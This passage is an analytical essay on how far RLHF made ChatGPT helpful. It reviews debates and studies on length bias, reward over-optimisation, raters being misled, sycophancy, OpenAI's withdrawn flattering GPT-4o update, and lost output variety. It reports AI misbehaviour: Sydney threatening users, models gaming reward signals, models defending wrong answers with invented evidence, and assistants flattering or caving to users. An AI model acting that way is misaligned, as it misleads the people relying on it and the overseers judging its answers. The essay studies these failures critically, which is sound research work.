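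Habryka thought the crux was whether supervised training on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect. Christiano believed it would. Habryka thought good dialogues would have been much more painful to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over controversial statements, which he blamed for the failure of earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations seem to allow finer control, if anything, and that earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

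Later evidence supports Christiano on what was possible without RLHF. LIMA became much better at conversation after 30 example dialogues were added to its training data, and Schulman thought a model trained on edited outputs could have come close to ChatGPT. Habryka has a better case on how difficult this would have been. Schulman said the supervised route would have been "non-trivial", and in 2022 there was no finished assistant to copy from. A company may well choose RLHF because it is the easier way to get a certain result, which makes it important to the business without making it the only cause of the model's helpfulness.

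The last premise, that ChatGPT's success measures what RLHF achieved, is doubtful. A product can attract billions in investment by showing people what language models can already do, even if it is only slightly more helpful than a model developers were already using. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of an extra $10 billion of investment in AI and attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano first found the $10 billion unreasonable. When Habryka explained that he was counting some $200–500 billion a year of spending across the whole industry, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Their agreement about investment doesn't show how much RLHF improved helpfulness. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people's ideas of language models lagged far behind reality, and that the gap would have closed anyway, probably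 with GPT-4.

Christiano later added a footnote to his essay saying he still thinks RLHF is great, but that people overestimate its practical effect on how systems behave compared with the other training techniques developers would have used instead.

### What Sydney's behaviour can show

An apparent natural experiment came in early 2023, when Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited number of users. It sometimes called itself Sydney, quarrelled with people and threatened some of them. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows language models closely, suggested that Microsoft had trained it with plain supervised learning on chat transcripts instead of using OpenAI's RLHF pipeline. If that was right, Habryka argued, the choice between supervised training and RLHF determined whether a company could sell the resulting product.

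Christiano accepted the theory but not the conclusion. He thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and that supervised training on highly rated data could have produced a much better model. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be far worse than ChatGPT's.

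The theory has never had much public support. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing ran on a "next-generation" model that Microsoft had customised for search and that incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. Microsoft confirmed later in March 2023 that the model was an early version of GPT-4. Neither company said in these statements whether the customised model went through RLHF. Even if the training method were known, it would be hard to attribute Sydney's behaviour to one training step, because Sydney also had a different base model from ChatGPT and searched the web, where users could plant pages for it to find.

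Schulman's interview with Patel weakens Habryka's inference further. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, and OpenAI first fine-tuned it with its full instruction-following system, which Schulman described as the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. The resulting models were occasionally amazing, but they were unreliable, made a lot up and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". If those models had been through reinforcement learning, as his description suggests, then an early GPT-4 could behave wildly with or without RLHF. So although Sydney is good evidence that fine-tuning can go badly wrong, it is poor evidence about which method would have prevented that.

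## Whether raters' preferences measure helpfulness

Most of the evidence for RLHF comes from asking people which of two answers they prefer. Treating the preferred answer as more helpful assumes that the raters noticed what was wrong with each answer, that they wanted what the user wanted, and that the answer people like best when they read it also serves them best afterwards.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it attributed the model's wordiness to its trainers' preference for long answers and to "well-known over-optimization issues". For the second cause, it cited a paper its researchers had published the month before.

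These two explanations need different tests. People who rate the finished model will notice if the reward model was inaccurate about raters' preferences, but if those preferences are themselves a poor guide to what helps, new ratings will contain the same error.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which raters were misled. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. Casper and colleagues think developers can largely fix careless rating, but they call people's capacity to be misled a fundamental limit, since the reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is good.

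### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions, with upvotes deciding which answer is better. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a better and a worse reply, as instructed. PPO made the answers longer on all three.

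To find out whether the answers had improved apart from getting longer, the researchers sorted them into 20-token length bands and compared the reward model's scores within each band. To see why this matters, suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones always score 1. If a model goes from 20 per cent long answers to 80 per cent, its average score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, even though answers of the same length score no better than before.

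They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. As a further check, they picked the longest of eight answers from the supervised model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, supervised model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
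| Win rate over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone did about as well as using a reward model trained on preferences. That reflects poorly on those reward models, but it doesn't mean the extra words were padding. On WebGPT, the model trained for length wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method (118 tokens against 141) and still won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. More descriptive answers may well be more helpful.

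The experiment used small models and AI judges, which may themselves favour longer answers. The WebGPT reward model was also poor, predicting 61.5 per cent of held-out preferences and only 52.6 per cent when the researchers balanced its training data for length, so it had learned little besides length. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT predicted about 70 per cent of raters' choices. In the work on Reddit summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, length explained only about a third of the gap between the preference-trained and supervised models. Length's share of the gain evidently varies a great deal with the data, and OpenAI's launch post does not give that share for ChatGPT.

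### When a higher score means a worse answer

Over-optimisation is the decline in quality that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they weakened the KL penalty too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the InstructGPT prompts and demonstrations. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

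The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score roughly followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for picking the best of n answers

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values, quality peaks when one picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 loses a quarter of the gain, and the best of 24 million is no better than a random answer.

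Part of the explanation is that choosing high-scoring answers favours those whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. The expected quality of an answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point above average. But errors of this kind would only slow the improvement. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be worse than that, perhaps because it was trained on few answers like the ones that optimisation favours.

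More comparisons helped. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how far this can go. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than about log M risks over-optimization. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. InstructGPT's rankings contained somewhere between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and moving from the lower figure to the higher one would raise the achievable gain by only about 7 per cent. The formula fitted their experiments well, but their gold standard was also a reward model and not a group of people.

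DPO drops the reward model but still has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4. It also reports that correcting for length doesn't eliminate the decline in win rates.

A rising reward score during training is therefore poor evidence that a model is becoming more helpful. InstructGPT's win rates don't have this problem, because people judged the finished models.

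### Approving wrong answers

The problem is harder if training teaches a model to win over the human judges themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

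| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on users' votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the share of correct answers, but the models then defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. One program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

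These findings are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. Wen and colleagues had checked their set-up by rewarding correct answers, which improved correctness. But that check replaced the original reward signals, so it couldn't have revealed a fault in them.

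The evaluators' job was also unusually hard, much harder than comparing two birthday poems. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on the questions more than 40 per cent of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong 50 per cent of the time.

Even without this study, it is well established that people approve of wrong answers. The crowd workers, for instance, gave high ratings to inaccurate imitations of ChatGPT. Casper and colleagues cite another study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with no time limit. It is still uncertain how much ordinary RLHF adds to the problem.

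### Agreeing with the user

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down from correct answers when the user merely expressed doubt, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

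To test whether raters favour this behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They used these features to predict which answer the crowdworkers had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

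They also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the result may reflect a preference for explanation as much as for flattery. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

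Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against this reward model, while using it to pick the best of several answers reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and demonstrations probably contributed too.

A newer study makes the link to preference data look even weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They graded how far the answers in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below show how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

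| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, although a model trained on many valid claims might still learn that agreeing is rewarded in general. The large figure for invalid moral claims comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask their own questions and vote on the replies. This evidence suggests that users can be more easily pleased than hired raters who have no stake in the answer, so asking users to judge the answers may not solve the problem.

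### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's increased sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

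Before release, a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that a model can do well in side-by-side comparisons and usage figures and still be worse for its users. It was not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It also isn't evidence against every kind of preference training, since OpenAI credited the main reward signal with restraining the behaviour. User feedback from the first few days after release helped change OpenAI's mind, so part of the trouble may have been that the test was too small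 and too brief.

### Usefulness outside the rating task

A defender of RLHF can reply that InstructGPT also did better on other measures, such as keeping to explicit limits like a length of two paragraphs. The same contractors made those judgements, but personal taste has little effect on counting paragraphs.

Experiments on real work can measure helpfulness without the rating task. The economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished faster and produced better work. The time saved is particularly convincing evidence of helpfulness, because a wordy or flattering answer doesn't make anybody finish sooner.

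This is strong evidence that ChatGPT was useful, but it can't show why, since the trial compared using ChatGPT with working without it, rather than with using a less thoroughly trained model. Suppose people need 30 minutes for a task on their own and 20 with ChatGPT. The trial would give the same result whether they would have needed 21 minutes or 28 with a supervised model on the same chat page. In the first case, the preference stage saved one of the ten minutes, and in the second it saved eight.

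To separate the causes, researchers would have to give some participants a base model with a good chat prompt, others a supervised model, and others the RLHF model. All three models would need the same pretraining and interface. Comparing the RLHF model with only the base model would test the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

### Less variety

Raters also can't detect a loss of variety by comparing two responses, however careful they are. A rater who sees two stories can say which is better, but can't tell whether the model would give a hundred other people nearly the same story. If raters prefer one kind of ending slightly more often than others, training makes it more common across the model's stories.

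In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked for tasks where this matters. Base models were consistently better than their tuned versions at producing random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and writing original creative work. The tuned models chose 7 too often and became almost fully predictable at some points in the games, and their writing tended to be pleasant rather than original. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

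*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) reports a similar trend within OpenAI's own series. In 4,374 stories from three models, successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different authors' points of view. Neither result isolates the effect of the preference stage, and the mistaken diagnosis of text-davinci-002 shows that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model too.

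How much a user loses depends on the request. Someone who wants to know what a line of code does needs one good answer, and it doesn't matter if everyone else gets the same one, but someone who wants ideas is worse off. If a model has 20 possible ideas for a story and produces each with equal probability, five attempts will give about 4.5 different ideas on average. If training puts 80 per cent of the probability on one favourite, five attempts will give only about two. The user can partly get around this by asking for five different ideas at once, but many users who ask separately will still get the favourite.

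This use is common, since more than half of the requests to InstructGPT were for writing or ideas. Most of the customers who made those requests would still have been worse off with a base model. A tuned model is most likely to be less helpful to people who can prompt a base model well and need many different outputs, such as a novelist looking for an unfamiliar voice or a sociologist who wants a model to imitate a varied population.
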